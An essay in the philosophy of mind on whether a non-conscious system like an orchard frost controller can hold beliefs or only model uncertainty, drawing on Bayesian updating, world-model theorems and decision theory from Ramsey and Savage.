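# Whether a non-conscious entity can believe, or only model uncertainty and act on it

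## The question, the argument and the terms it needs

A frost controller in an orchard estimates the probability of frost, updates that estimate with each sensor reading, and switches on a heater when the expected loss from frozen blossom exceeds the cost of heating. It does this reliably, and hardly anyone supposes that it feels anything, but does it believe that frost is coming?

Many systems predict, weigh risks and act well, but may have no experience at all. Philosophers disagree about whether such a system can have beliefs or only models an uncertain world and acts on the model. One argument that it can't have beliefs is that believing something means being able to say it, stand by it and defend it, and only a conscious being can do that. Most of the words in this argument have looser everyday senses that would make the argument fail, so they need definitions first.

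### The terms

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) defines belief, in the philosopher's sense, as the attitude of taking something to be the case. Its examples are ordinary ones, such as believing that we have heads or that a coffee mug is on the desk. In everyday English, Urdu or Swahili, "I believe that..." often signals either a faith-like conviction or that the speaker is unsure, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. The philosopher's definition requires neither, so although the controller plainly has no faith-like conviction about frost, it could still have a belief about it.

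People believe propositions, which are what declarative sentences express. "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" express the same one. People can take different attitudes to the same proposition. One fruit grower may hope for frost tonight because it would kill pests, while her neighbour fears it and a third person simply believes it will come. The controller's estimate also concerns a proposition, but it takes the form of a number between 0 and 1. Philosophers call a person's degree of confidence on that scale a credence. Engineers use "belief state" for a probability distribution that a machine updates and acts on, but we can't tell from the term whether the machine believes anything.

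A person can believe something without thinking about it at the moment. Suppose Kai reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites, doesn't think about it for days, and then remembers it. His belief is standing during those days and becomes occurrent when he recalls it. Nearly all of anyone's beliefs are standing ones at any given time, and people keep them through dreamless sleep. So the claim that belief requires consciousness has to mean that a believer must be the kind of entity that has experiences, since it cannot sensibly mean that a person must be conscious of each belief for as long as they hold it.

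Consciousness here means having experience, so that there is something it is like to be the entity. The word is also used for information that is available for report and for the control of behaviour. A phone's battery reading is available in this way, since it determines the figure on the screen and triggers the power-saving routine, but nobody infers from this that the phone has experience. The frost estimate is likewise available to the heater switch, and would be available for report if someone wired it to a display. The non-conscious entity in the question lacks experience but may have any amount of available information.

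"Language game" is Ludwig Wittgenstein's name for a rule-governed practice in which words have their use, such as reporting, promising or giving reasons. A recording of the words "I promise" makes no promise, because nobody can hold the recording to it. Explication here means putting into statements what a model holds only implicitly, so that someone can question, defend or withdraw it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells the philosopher Daniel Dennett's example of a chess program that almost always tries to get its queen out early. No line of its code contains that rule; the tendency emerges from many other strategies. An observer who writes "it tries to get its queen out early" has explicated the tendency, and others can now dispute the claim. Endorsement goes further than explication, because it means taking a proposition as true and answering for it. Containing information,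 as a tide table does, is not enough.

### Four accounts of belief, and what they make of the controller

Philosophers do not agree on what belief is. The four main kinds of theory have different implications for whether the controller has beliefs.

Representationalists hold that to believe a proposition is to have a stored representation of it that plays a certain role. Jerry Fodor takes the representation to be a sentence in an inner "language of thought", ready for use in inference and planning. For Fred Dretske, beliefs are states whose function is to track the world, and they must belong to an integrated network and be acquired partly through associative learning. The controller has a state whose function is to track frost, but it is a single state used in a single comparison, and Dretske denied full-fledged beliefs in a rather similar case. Certain marine bacteria contain tiny magnets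 that align with the Earth's field and steer them down, away from oxygen-rich water that is toxic to them. Dretske held that the magnets represent the direction of safer water, but that the bacteria have no full-fledged beliefs because they lack the network and the learning. He regarded the question of how rich the network must be as a matter of terminology, not a deep fact.

Dispositionalists say that a belief, like extraversion, is a pattern of dispositions rather than an item inside the head. The tradition goes back to Gilbert Ryle. In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, Schwitzgebel widens the pattern to include dispositions to have certain experiences and draw certain conclusions, as well as to behave in certain ways. The controller has only a small part of this pattern. It will act as though frost is coming, but it will not feel surprise if the night stays mild, say "yes"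 if the grower asks, or conclude that the pond may freeze too. In a later article, *Superficialism about Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, Schwitzgebel holds that an entity with no experience at all could be at best an in-between case of a believer.

For interpretationists, to have beliefs is to be open to a certain kind of interpretation. Donald Davidson's interpreter works out a creature's language, beliefs and desires together, and so cannot interpret the controller, which utters nothing. Dennett asks only that attributing beliefs and desires should capture patterns in behaviour that are hard to see from physics or from knowledge of the design. It is less clear whether the controller meets this test. According to *Dennett's Ark*, a review of his work in the London Review of Books, he sometimes extends the treatment even to a thermostat, but anyone who has read the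 controller's manual can predict it without mentioning belief. There is also some doubt about whether having a belief is an internal matter of fact, like having a virus, or is more like having style or talent, where the answer depends partly on the questioner's interests. Dennett contrasts these two pictures in *True Believers*.

Functionalists identify belief by its causal role, meaning its typical causes and effects. On the usual list, looking at something in good light produces beliefs about it, beliefs combine with desires to produce intentions, believing the premises of an easy inference leads to believing the conclusion, and believing something leads to asserting it when sincerity is called for. The controller has rough counterparts of the roles in perception and action, but it does very little inference and asserts nothing. If belief requires assertion, neither the controller nor any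 dog has beliefs. Brian Loar, one of the few functionalists to spell the roles out, emphasized perception and action, and the controller comes fairly close to satisfying a list like his.

The computer scientist John McCarthy had already made a very similar case in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), where he gave a simple thermostat exactly three possible beliefs: that the room is too cold, that it is too hot, and that it is OK. He defined a predicate B(s, p), true when the machine in state s believes the sentence p, and asked whether B is a good ascription. In a good ascription, the beliefs change sensibly with observation, are consistent with one another, and explain the machine's behaviour as a way of reaching its goals. It also uses no more beliefs than it needs, so stones get none. The thermostat meets these criteria, but McCarthy admitted that nobody needs the ascription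 to understand thermostats, and that he defended it partly to provoke people who thought such talk mere sloppiness. He did find it useful for repairs. If someone has cut the wires to the furnace, it helps to say that the thermostat still knows the room is cold.

He also conceded that the thermostat has no beliefs about its own beliefs, and that it need not understand the concept "too cold", because the structure of that sentence is "a part of our language, not its". A critic of machine belief can respond that if the sentence belongs only to the observers, perhaps the belief does too.

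### The argument

In numbered form, with its conclusion last, the argument is this:

1. Modelling uncertainty and acting on it takes only states that track the world and guide action.
2. Believing takes more. The believer must state and endorse what its model says, and stating and endorsing are moves in a language game.
3. An entity without consciousness cannot make those moves, though it may produce the words.
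4. So an entity without consciousness can model uncertainty and act on it, but it cannot believe.

The denial of belief depends only on premises 2 and 3. Premise 1 is included to block the obvious reply that anything which handles uncertainty so competently must have beliefs about what it is handling. It also presupposes that tracking the world and guiding action don't require conscious experience, which seems a safe assumption for the controller.

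Premise 2 is false if it requires a believer to have actually stated the proposition. Anyone who believes that there are eight planets also believes that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on, and has never stated most of this. A Muscovite in 1937 may believe that Stalin's purges are wrong and take great care never to say so. The premise can reasonably require only a standing ability to state and endorse the proposition, silently if need be. More entities meet this weaker requirement. A language model, an AI system that produces text in reply to text, will state on request that Paris is the capital of France and defend the statement when challenged. Only premise 3 could then rule it out as a believer, and the whole dispute is about whether it has endorsed anything or only produced the words of an endorsement.

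No single author is known to have made the argument in this form, and it would be unfair to attribute all of it to any of the people whose ideas it uses. Davidson drew a distinction close to the one between modelling and believing. Marcia Cavell's introduction to his *Problems of Rationality* (2004) quotes him as holding that information, and even ends and strategies, can be present in a system that nobody can interpret as having them. He also distinguished the many abilities creatures use to get about successfully from those that require thought, and he tied thought to communication with others. Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom also tied belief closely to language.

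Lance, in *Some Reflections on the Sport of Language*, accepts the link but uses a different comparison to describe it. In his view, language is a sport and mental states are part of its equipment. A football is a physical thing that players can kick, but it is a football only because of the rules about what they may properly do with it. He thinks beliefs are physical and depend on rules in the same way. The comparison suggests that the controller's stored number might have the right physical makeup and still not be a belief, because it isn't part of any sport.

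Smithies links belief to consciousness in *Belief as a Feeling of Conviction*, where he holds that to believe something is to feel convinced of it, or to be disposed to. That would rule out a non-conscious believer without any premise about language. Writing about AI is a separate source of the suspicion that words can come without thought. *Talking about Large Language Models*, for example, warns that a conversation with such a system can create the illusion of a thinking creature. Davidson also denied that fluent answers show that a computer means anything. As Cavell reports it, he thought that meaning requires a history of dealings with other speakers and with objects in a shared world. A robot might acquire such a history and still feel nothing, so Davidson's view is not enough to support premise 3, which needs a separate argument that the missing ingredient is consciousness.

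### Two separate demands

The table separates language from consciousness because the two occur together in adult humans and are easy to treat as one requirement. "Language" here means only producing sentences and responding to them competently, because whether that amounts to stating and endorsing is disputed in premise 3.

| | Without consciousness | With consciousness |
|---|---|---|
| Without language | The frost controller | A dog |
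| With language | A zombie; a language model, on the common view | An adult human |

A zombie is a hypothetical being, imagined by philosophers, that behaves and functions exactly as a human does but has no experience. Grouping the language model with the zombie is provisional. Schwitzgebel reports that scientific and popular opinion strongly favours the view that AI systems are not yet meaningfully conscious, but he expects that consensus to break down, perhaps soon. The dog's classification assumes that dogs have experiences, which few people now doubt.

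Both the language requirement and the consciousness requirement exclude the controller, but only the first excludes the dog and only the second excludes the zombie. One can therefore accept either requirement without the other. Someone who accepts premise 2 and rejects premise 3 may end up attributing beliefs to a language model but not to a dog, and a follower of Smithies could do the reverse. The argument needs both requirements, and only the adult human meets both.

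Dogs are an awkward case even for those who think belief requires language. *Donald Davidson*, a set of teaching notes, cites Wittgenstein's remark that a dog can expect its master to beat it, but not to beat it tomorrow. The remark leaves room for a middle position, in which a creature without language has some simple attitudes but lacks those that need words to specify them.

The controller fails both demands, which limits its use as an example. Most people's first reaction is that it believes nothing, but this doesn't show which failure is responsible. The reaction may instead come from the controller's extreme simplicity, which was also what counted against Dretske's bacteria. A complex enough machine might avoid that objection without speaking or feeling anything.

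## How a system models uncertainty and acts on it

According to premise 1, modelling uncertainty and acting on it requires only states that track the world and guide action. One way to test this is to describe everything the frost controller does and see whether that requires any mental terms.

### The controller's arithmetic

At this time of year, frost comes on one night in five, so the controller starts each evening with a stored frost probability of 0.2. Its sensor signals cold with probability 0.9 if frost is coming and 0.3 if it isn't. Heating costs 30 and prevents a loss of 100.

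Before any signal, the expected loss from leaving the heater off is 0.2 × 100 = 20. This is less than the heating cost of 30, so the heater stays off. Then the sensor signals cold. The probability of frost and a cold signal is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, and the probability of a mild night and a cold signal is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. The total probability of a cold signal is therefore 0.42, and the probability of frost given that signal is 0.18/0.42, or about 0.43. The expected loss from leaving the heater off is now about 43, which exceeds the cost of heating, so the heater comes on. This calculation applies Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence.

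If the sensor gives several signals in a night, and each depends only on whether frost is coming, the controller repeats the calculation for each signal, starting from the previous result.

| Signals so far | Probability of frost | Expected loss without heating | Heater |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 20 | Off |
| Cold | 0.43 | 43 | On |
| Not cold | 0.03 | 3 | Off |
| Cold, cold | 0.69 | 69 | On |
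| One of each, in either order | 0.10 | 10 | Off |

After one cold signal, the controller turns on the heater even though it considers frost less likely than not. Over 100 typical nights with one signal each, the heater will run on 18 frosty nights and 24 mild ones. Most of the heating is wasted, but the grower's total cost is 1,460, including the two frosts the sensor misses, compared with 2,000 for never heating and 3,000 for always heating.

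A person can buy fire insurance without believing that her house will burn down. Likewise, a running heater is poor evidence that its controller believes frost is coming. If the controller has any attitude about frost, a credence of 0.43 is a better candidate than belief, though whether anyone could infer that credence from its choices is a separate problem.

A simpler device would connect the sensor directly to the heater. With one signal a night, it would behave exactly as the controller does, but it would contain no probability. If the cost of heating rises to 50 and the grower enters the new figure, the controller will stop heating on a single cold signal, because 43 is less than 50, while the simpler device will go on heating until someone rewires it. The stored probability therefore affects what the controller does, and its effect can be described using only numbers, signals and a switch.

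### Belief states

Most machines that deal with uncertainty face a world that changes while they measure it and may change because of what they do. Engineers model this as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the machine never sees the true state of the world and must act on observations that depend on that state. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) describes the process using hidden states x, actions a, observations o, and a starting distribution over the hidden states. T(x′ | x, a) is the probability that action a takes the world from state x to state x′. Z(o | x) is the probability of observation o in state x.

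The belief state b gives a probability b(x) to each hidden state. When the machine has taken action a and received observation o, Bayes' rule turns b into a new belief state b′:

b′(x′) = Z(o | x′) × [Σₓ T(x′ | x, a) b(x)] / Pr(o | b, a)

The sum in square brackets is the predicted probability of x′. For every state x the world might have been in, it multiplies the old probability of x by the chance of moving from x to x′, then adds the results. Z(o | x′) weights this prediction by how probable the observation is in x′. Dividing by Pr(o | b, a), the total probability of the observation, makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

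Suppose clouds may roll in between signals and cancel an approaching frost with probability 0.2, while a mild night always stays mild. After one cold signal, the controller's probability of frost is 0.43. The prediction step lowers this to 0.8 × 0.43 = 0.34. The next signal is "not cold", which has probability 0.1 if frost is still coming and 0.7 if it isn't. Multiplying these by the predicted probabilities of frost and no frost, 0.34 and 0.66, gives 0.034 and 0.46. The new probability of frost is therefore 0.034/0.494, about 0.07, and the controller turns the heater off.

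Engineers call b a belief partly to distinguish it from the actual state of the world, which appears in the same formula. Like an opinion, b can be wrong and changes with evidence, and two machines in the same orchard may have different values of b because they received different signals. Bayesian statisticians had also long treated probabilities as degrees of belief. b also summarises the past. As Nayebi notes, classical results show that a machine can act optimally using b alone. In the table, one cold signal and one other signal lead to 0.10 in either order, so the controller can discard its record of the order without losing anything it needs. The calculations would be the same if engineers had called b "the summary" instead.

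### What competence requires

The classical results leave open whether a machine could do equally well without anything like a belief state. Nayebi proves that under certain conditions it couldn't. The proof turns prediction into betting and measures performance by regret, the proportion by which a machine's chance of success falls short of the best possible.

The key case is two histories that end in the same observation but call for opposite bets. For example, the latest signal may be cold on two different nights. On the first night, the previous signal was also cold, and the probability of frost is 0.69. On the second, the previous signal was "not cold", and the probability is 0.10. A device that stores only the latest signal is in the same internal state on both nights, so it has to bet the same way on both. Its best policy is to bet against frost. That is the better bet on the second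 night, but on the first it wins with probability 0.31, while betting on frost would win with probability 0.69. The device's average regret over the two nights is 28%, and any device that does better must have a memory that distinguishes them.

In general, if the probabilities are at least ½ + γ after one history and at most ½ − γ after the other, a machine that never distinguishes the two histories has an average regret of at least 2γ/(1 + 2γ). Nayebi says the theorem requires "belief-like memory" and makes no claim about consciousness. The word "like" matters because a device with two internal states labelled A and B could tell these nights apart without storing a probability.

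More capable agents must contain more accurate models of their world. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study agents that receive a goal and choose actions to achieve it. They assume a world with finitely many states, in which the agent can get from any state to any other and the transition probabilities don't change over time. The agent sees the full state, has at least two actions and doesn't randomise. Its goals are sequences of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. For each goal, its probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable, where δ is its failure rate.

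Given all this, anyone who can observe which actions the agent chooses for which goals can calculate an estimate of every transition probability P in its world. The error is at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

When a transition has a probability of 0.5, an estimate of that probability from an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 on goals of up to 101 sub-goals is off by at most 0.075. The estimate improves as the failure rate falls or the goals get longer.

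The method asks the agent to choose between two goals. Suppose a pump starts on 35% of attempts, and the agent must commit with its first action to getting either at most k starts or more than k starts in its next 20 attempts. An optimal agent commits to whichever outcome is more probable, so it chooses "more than k" when k is 6 or less and "at most k" when k is 7 or more. Dividing the switching point, 7, by the 20 attempts gives 35%. Richens and colleagues also tried a version of the method on agents trained in a random world of 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the recovered probabilities still had a low average error.

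The theorem does not extend to agents whose goals concern only the next step. Richens and colleagues construct an agent that is optimal for all such goals whatever the transition probabilities are, so its choices carry no information about those probabilities. The frost controller is closer to this kind of agent, because it has a single goal and its heater does not affect whether frost comes. The cheap device can match the controller for one signal a night without containing a model. The controller contains a model of frost because its designer put one there, not because the task required it.

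In the theorem about general agents, "world model" means an approximation of the transition probabilities, and the theorem shows that the agent's choices determine one. Richens and colleagues say this doesn't show that the agent uses the model for planning, and that it supports no deeper claims about what the agent knows. An extension of the theorem makes these limits more obvious. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, allows agents that randomise and worlds that they can't fully see. The result still holds if the goals concern the true states of the world, though the error is larger and δ must be below one half. An agent might then achieve a goal with no way of telling that it has done so. If the goals concern only what the agent observes, the agent may be optimal and carry no information about the world behind its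 observations, as in the extreme case where every state looks the same.

These results support premise 1. A broadly competent agent must have predictive information, and the proofs assume nothing about minds. The results give less support for inferring belief from competence, because "contains a world model" means only that someone could calculate the probabilities from what the agent does.

### Reading beliefs into a mechanism

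"Belief" has a similar technical sense in active inference, a neuroscience theory based on the free energy principle. According to the theory, organisms perceive and act in ways that reduce free energy, which roughly measures how badly their sensory input fits a model of its causes. Each internal state of a system corresponds to a probability distribution over states of the outside world, and theorists call this distribution the system's belief.

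*Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021) examines where this correspondence comes from. In the versions it discusses, theorists start with the joint long-run statistics of the system and its surroundings. For each sensory state, they pair the average internal state with the average external state. An internal state then encodes a bell curve centred on the external state paired with it.

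An obvious criticism is that these beliefs are part of the modeller's description. The modeller needs the statistics of the outside world to draw up the pairing, but the system need not have them. Even a stone in a field seems to qualify as having such beliefs. Its core temperature follows its surface temperature, which follows the air temperature, so a modeller could pair each core temperature with a bell curve over air temperatures. The curves might be quite accurate, but attributing them to the stone explains nothing it does, which is why McCarthy's criteria gave stones no beliefs. A defender of active inference can fairly answer that cells and brains act on their surroundings, and that their internal states help to explain how. But that explanation depends on the states' role in action, which the pairing alone doesn't establish.

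Virgo and colleagues offer a stricter test of their own. In their framework a machine is just a set of internal states, a set of possible inputs and a rule for how inputs change the state. An interpretation adds some hypotheses, a model that says how probable each input is under each hypothesis, and a map from each internal state to probabilities for the hypotheses. In the simplest case, where the hypotheses concern something that stays fixed, the interpretation is consistent if the following equation holds whenever an input can take the machine from an old state to a new one:

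(probability of hypothesis in old state) × (probability of input given hypothesis) = (probability of input in old state) × (probability of hypothesis in new state)

This is Bayes' rule, used here as a condition on how a physical system changes. For the frost controller and a cold signal, the equation is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.42 × 0.43, and both sides come to 0.18. Whether an interpretation fits a machine is therefore a factual question. If a machine has finitely many states and every input might send it from any state to any other, only trivial interpretations fit.

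But a machine can have more than one consistent interpretation. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a counting machine, which can be adapted to the orchard. Suppose a device counts cold nights and other nights, starting both counts at 1. After three cold nights and one other, the counts are 4 and 2. One can interpret the device as estimating the proportion of cold nights at the site, which could be anything from 0 to 1. The probability of a cold night tomorrow is then 4/6, or 0.67. One can also interpret it as deciding between a harsh winter, in which three nights in four are cold, and a mild winter, in which one in four is. In that case only the difference between the counts matters, and each cold night triples the odds of a harsh winter. The odds are now 9 to 1, so the probability of a cold night tomorrow is 0.70.

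Both interpretations satisfy the equation for every possible input. They differ on which hypotheses the device is considering and what it expects tomorrow, and nothing in its workings favours either. The test also doesn't depend on the device's surroundings. A frost controller in a heated greenhouse would pass, although its probabilities would be badly wrong. The same chip, with the same numbers, would still pass if a bank used it to flag fraudulent payments.

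Virgo and colleagues allow that wider facts, such as what a designer intended or what evolution selected for, might decide between interpretations. Dretske's account of representation relies on facts of this kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his account holds that an organism represents a condition when one of its subsystems is in a state that it has the function of entering only if that condition holds. Dretske's example of magnet-carrying bacteria fits this definition, because the magnet's function is to point them towards safer water. Because the definition depends on function, a representation can also be wrong. If someone moved a northern bacterium to the southern hemisphere, where magnetic north slopes upwards instead of downwards, the same magnet would lead it to the toxic surface.

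The magnet's state tracks the world, guides movement and can be wrong. Dretske didn't make language a condition of belief, but he still declined to call that state a full-fledged belief. Tracking and guiding are therefore not enough for belief, even on an account that allows animals to have beliefs. The controller's states come in degrees, but like the magnet, it doesn't learn, because its figures of 0.9 and 0.3 were set at the factory. A controller that learned to adjust those figures, and used them in estimates of many other things, would come closer to what Dretske asked for. It would still have no language, and its designers would have had no reason to make it conscious.

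### Uncertainty that belongs to the system

A system may store information that leaves a question open without being uncertain about it. Rosa (2026), in *Can machines be uncertain?*, illustrates the difference with people. Someone may be completely sure that there are intelligent aliens on a distant planet even though his evidence leaves the question open. Someone else may doubt that he can learn Italian despite having conclusive evidence that he can. Rosa calls uncertainty in the information "epistemic" and uncertainty in the system's own stance "subjective". If a machine stores a frost probability of 0.43 in a file that no part of it ever reads, the file contains only epistemic uncertainty.

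A stored number is the system's own uncertainty only if it has the right effects. If a system stores 0.9 for a proposition p and is then prompted to decide whether not-p, the stored 0.9 should cause it to return 0.1. If it returns 1, it is treating not-p as certain and isn't uncertain about p. The number should also combine properly with others. If the system also stores 0.8 for an independent proposition q, and it follows the rules of probability, it should return 0.72 for "p and q". Rosa describes such a system as implicitly uncertain about "p and q" even before it multiplies the two numbers.

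The frost controller does well on this test. It already uses 0.57 for a mild night whenever it uses 0.43 for frost, so it would return the right figure if someone added a way to query it. The number also affects its actions as uncertainty should. A machine that assigned frost a probability of 1 would heat at any cost below 100, but the controller heats only at costs up to 43.

Other systems are harder to classify. Rosa imagines one that calculates a probability of 0.96 that a director will make a new film and, because this exceeds 0.95, simply prints that he will. In another example, a neural network assigns 0.85 to a proposition, and the larger system around it treats anything above 0.8 as true and draws further conclusions from it. Rosa prefers to say that these systems are not uncertain, since the number doesn't do what uncertainty does in the system as a whole. The alternative is to say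 that they are uncertain but ignore their uncertainty, which has some appeal because it explains what seems wrong with them. His main objection is that this view needs a rule for when a whole inherits the uncertainty of its parts, and it is unclear what the rule would be.

A cruder orchard controller might convert any frost probability above 0.4 into the plain statement "frost", then use that statement to drain the pipes, cancel the pickers and order more fuel. On Rosa's view it isn't uncertain about frost, even though its memory contains the figure 0.43. It also acts much more as if frost were coming than the original controller does. If belief depended only on functional role, this system would, oddly, have a stronger claim to believe that frost is coming than the better-designed original.

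Rosa sets consciousness aside, and his test mentions only causes and effects, so premise 1 still stands. The argument's conclusion is harder to defend. If the controller itself is uncertain whether frost is coming, then anyone who denies that it could ever have beliefs must say that it can be uncertain about frost but could never reach a belief about it. They can avoid this by rejecting Rosa's talk of attitudes and insisting that the controller has only a stored number with certain effects. But they must then explain why a state with the same effects in a person would be anything more, and that explanation would have to rely on language or consciousness.

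## Whether degrees of belief can be read off from choices

One objection is that anything that chooses coherently under risk has degrees of belief simply because it chooses that way. On this view, the controller acts on a frost probability of 0.43, so it believes to degree 0.43 that frost is coming, whether or not it can say so or feel anything. If the objection is right, premise 1 already grants the controller everything that belief requires, and the argument fails before questions of language or consciousness arise.

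The objection is at least relevant to whether a machine can believe. Titelbaum, in *Beliefs and Degrees of Belief*, places credence in the same family of attitudes as belief, disbelief and certainty. So if a machine's choices could establish that it has credences, they would establish that it has at least one belief-like attitude.

### Measuring belief by betting

People's choices depend both on how likely they think an outcome is and on how much they want it. In "Truth and Probability", written in 1926, the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey found a way to separate the two without knowing either in advance.

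Suppose a woman would rather have a holiday than a bicycle. Ramsey's method begins with a proposition whose truth she doesn't care about for its own sake, such as that a coin will land heads. Suppose she has no preference between "holiday if heads, bicycle if tails" and "bicycle if heads, holiday if tails". If she thought heads more likely, she would prefer the first, and if she thought tails more likely, she would prefer the second, so her credence in heads must be one half. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* points out that this definition presupposes that her credences in a proposition and its negation add up to 1.

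The coin can then be used to measure her desires. If she is indifferent between a weekend away and a coin toss for the holiday or the bicycle, the weekend's value is midway between theirs. Repeating this with other prizes produces a scale, on which the holiday might be worth 100 and the bicycle 0. Finally, she considers a bet that gives her the holiday if a certain horse wins on Saturday and the bicycle otherwise. If the bet is worth 43 to her, her credence that the horse will win is

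(value of bet − value of worse prize) / (value of better prize − value of worse prize) = (43 − 0)/(100 − 0) = 0.43

In 1937 the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti defined a person's probability for an event more directly, as the rate at which she will bet on it. If a ticket pays €1 in the event of frost and she will buy or sell it for 43 cents, her probability of frost is 0.43. People whose rates break the rules of probability can be made to lose money for certain. For example, someone who pays 50 cents for a ticket on frost and 60 cents for a ticket on no frost has spent €1.10 and will get back exactly €1.

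However, de Finetti may not offer the objection much support. *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability* contrasts him with other subjectivists, who commonly treat probabilities as coherent degrees of belief, and argues that the usual objections to his theory overlook its instrumentalism. If probabilities are instruments, a betting rate can be useful without describing anyone's state of mind.

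The American statistician Leonard Savage proved the best-known result of this kind in 1954. His axioms concern a person's preferences among acts, where an act assigns an outcome to every state of the world. She must be able to compare any two acts, and if she prefers A to B and B to C, she must prefer A to C. Her preference between two acts must also not depend on states in which both have the same outcome. Savage proved that preferences satisfying these and several technical axioms can be represented as maximising expected utility under exactly one probability function. The theorem also fixes the utilities, apart from the choice of zero and unit.

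Some of the technical axioms are very demanding. Elliott notes in *Betting against the Zen Monk* (2019) that Savage needs every possible assignment of outcomes to states to count as an act, and uncountably many states. The orchard grower would need a preference about an act that makes frost ruin her blossom on a night without frost. Elliott quotes the philosopher James Joyce, who calls the way such theories obtain unique representations "mostly smoke and mirrors".

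### What "can be represented as" leaves open

Even for someone who satisfies every axiom, the theorem shows only how her preferences can be represented. Meacham and Weisberg, in *Rejecting Representationalism*, compare this with a bank machine, which can be represented as a tireless human teller but isn't one. They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes takes on Moriarty's credences and utilities but somehow keeps his own preferences. Savage's theorem still assigns him the same probabilities as before, although they no longer match his credences.

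Two machines can each maximise expected utility, make identical choices and still have different credences. Suppose an engineer builds a twin of the frost controller with half the original's starting odds of frost, 1 to 8 instead of 1 to 4. A cold signal triples the odds in both machines, so the twin's odds remain half the original's. The engineer also doubles the costs if frost comes, to 60 with heating and 200 without. On a mild night, heating still costs 30 and leaving the heater off costs nothing.

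| | Credence in frost | Expected cost with heating | Expected cost without | Heater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, before any signal | 0.20 | 30 | 20 | Off |
| Twin, before any signal | 0.11 | 33 | 22 | Off |
| Original, after a cold signal | 0.43 | 30 | 43 | On |
| Twin, after a cold signal | 0.27 | 38 | 55 | On |

After the cold signal, the twin's odds are 3 to 8, so its credence is 3/11, or about 0.27. Its expected cost is (3/11 × 60) + (8/11 × 30), or about 38, with heating and 3/11 × 200, or about 55, without. Both figures are 14/11 times the original's, so heating has the lower expected cost for both. After any series of signals, the twin's lower odds and higher costs multiply both expected costs by the same factor, so the twin always does what the original does.

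Offering the machines more bets won't reveal their different degrees of belief if the twin counts every gain and loss double on a frosty night. Both machines would then value a ticket that pays 10 if there is frost the same as a guaranteed payment of 4.29. The original considers frost more likely than rolling a one or a two with a fair die, and the twin considers it less likely. Yet the twin would still rather bet on frost than on the die, because winnings on a frosty night are worth twice as much to it.

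Savage's theorem singles out one probability function only if we assume that an outcome has the same value in every state. Applying his method to a full set of the twin's preferences would wrongly give it a credence of 0.43. People may be more like the twin than the original, since an umbrella, for example, is worth more to them in the rain. Meacham and Weisberg doubt that representations that ignore such differences describe people correctly.

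The device that connects the sensor directly to the heater contains no probability, but it also makes the same choices when there is one signal a night. So three machines make the same choices, though one has a credence of 0.43, another has a credence of 0.27, and the third has none.

Lyle Zynda (2000) raised a related difficulty. He replaced each credence p with 9p + 1, so that degrees of belief ran from 1 to 10, and adjusted the rule for choosing so that every choice stayed the same. The controller's 0.43 for frost becomes 4.9 and its 0.57 for a mild night becomes 6.1. These add up to 11, although certainty is only 10, so the new degrees of belief break the laws of probability. If this is only a change of units, like converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, then the theorem can't show that a person's degrees of belief really are probabilities, since that would also depend on the units. The twin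 can't be dismissed as a change of units, because no such change could make frost more likely than a given roll of a die on one scale and less likely than the same roll on the other.

### Choice as evidence of credence

Advocates of the theorem need an extra assumption to connect its probability function with what someone actually thinks. Meacham and Weisberg argue that the assumption is unjustified if it is an empirical claim about people and uninteresting if it isn't.

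Much evidence contradicts the empirical claim that people maximise expected utility. Many people will drive across town to save $10 on a $50 grocery bill, but not to save $10 on a $2,295 computer. Someone may leave a room because of a cockroach she knows is harmless. One can defend the theory by saying that the shoppers get great satisfaction from a proportionally larger discount, or that the person who leaves assigns enormous utility to avoiding cockroaches. But if utility includes every impulse that affects behaviour, it no longer measures what people value, and we learn very little about someone from being told that she maximises expected utility.

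This part of the criticism does not apply to the controller, because it calculates expected costs and never panics. But we know this from its design, not its choices.

Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek (2007) described a Zen monk who is indifferent among all things. He looks across a valley and believes that the mountain on the other side is Everest and not K2. He has credences but no preferences, so his choices reveal nothing about his credences. They argued that if such a monk is even conceivable, no account that ties credence conceptually to preference can be right.

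People with ordinary desires can also have preferences that fit more than one set of credences, so Elliott thinks it misses the point to reply that even a monk would prefer the end of suffering to a kick in the shins. He accepts that someone's actual preferences don't always fix her credences, but he doubts that many advocates of the preference-based approach thought they did. Ramsey called the degree of a belief "a causal property of it", meaning that the belief helps to cause the preference and isn't identical to it. He also regarded the psychology behind his method as only a useful approximation. In *Probability and Partial Belief*, a postscript written in 1929, he replaced his psychological reading of subjective probability with a consistency condition on the theory that people maximise expected utility. Savage likewise described his axioms as a highly idealised theory of a rational person.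 On Elliott's reading, both men meant to measure credence under favourable conditions and left open what else it might involve.

Elliott's own solution also considers what someone would choose if she had the same credences but different desires. He imagines a robot called Robo whose head contains two compartments, labelled "bel" and "des". Many combinations of their states produce the same behaviour, so investigators can't tell what Robo thinks just by watching him. But they can hold "bel" fixed, put "des" into every possible state and record what Robo would do. Two sets of credences that lead to the same choices under one set of desires will lead to different choices under another.

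This method distinguishes the controllers. If an engineer gives the twin the original's costs without changing the twin's probability, the twin's expected loss without heating after a cold signal is 27. That is less than 30, so the twin leaves the heater off, while the original switches it on. The directly wired device has no stored probability to hold fixed, so it has no credence by this method.

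But the engineer has to know which part of the machine to leave alone, and this undermines the original objection. The objection was that coherent choice is enough for degrees of belief, but Elliott's method also requires facts about what produces the choices. On a more cautious version of the objection, a system has credences if it contains states that combine with its desires in the right way, and the controller might still qualify.

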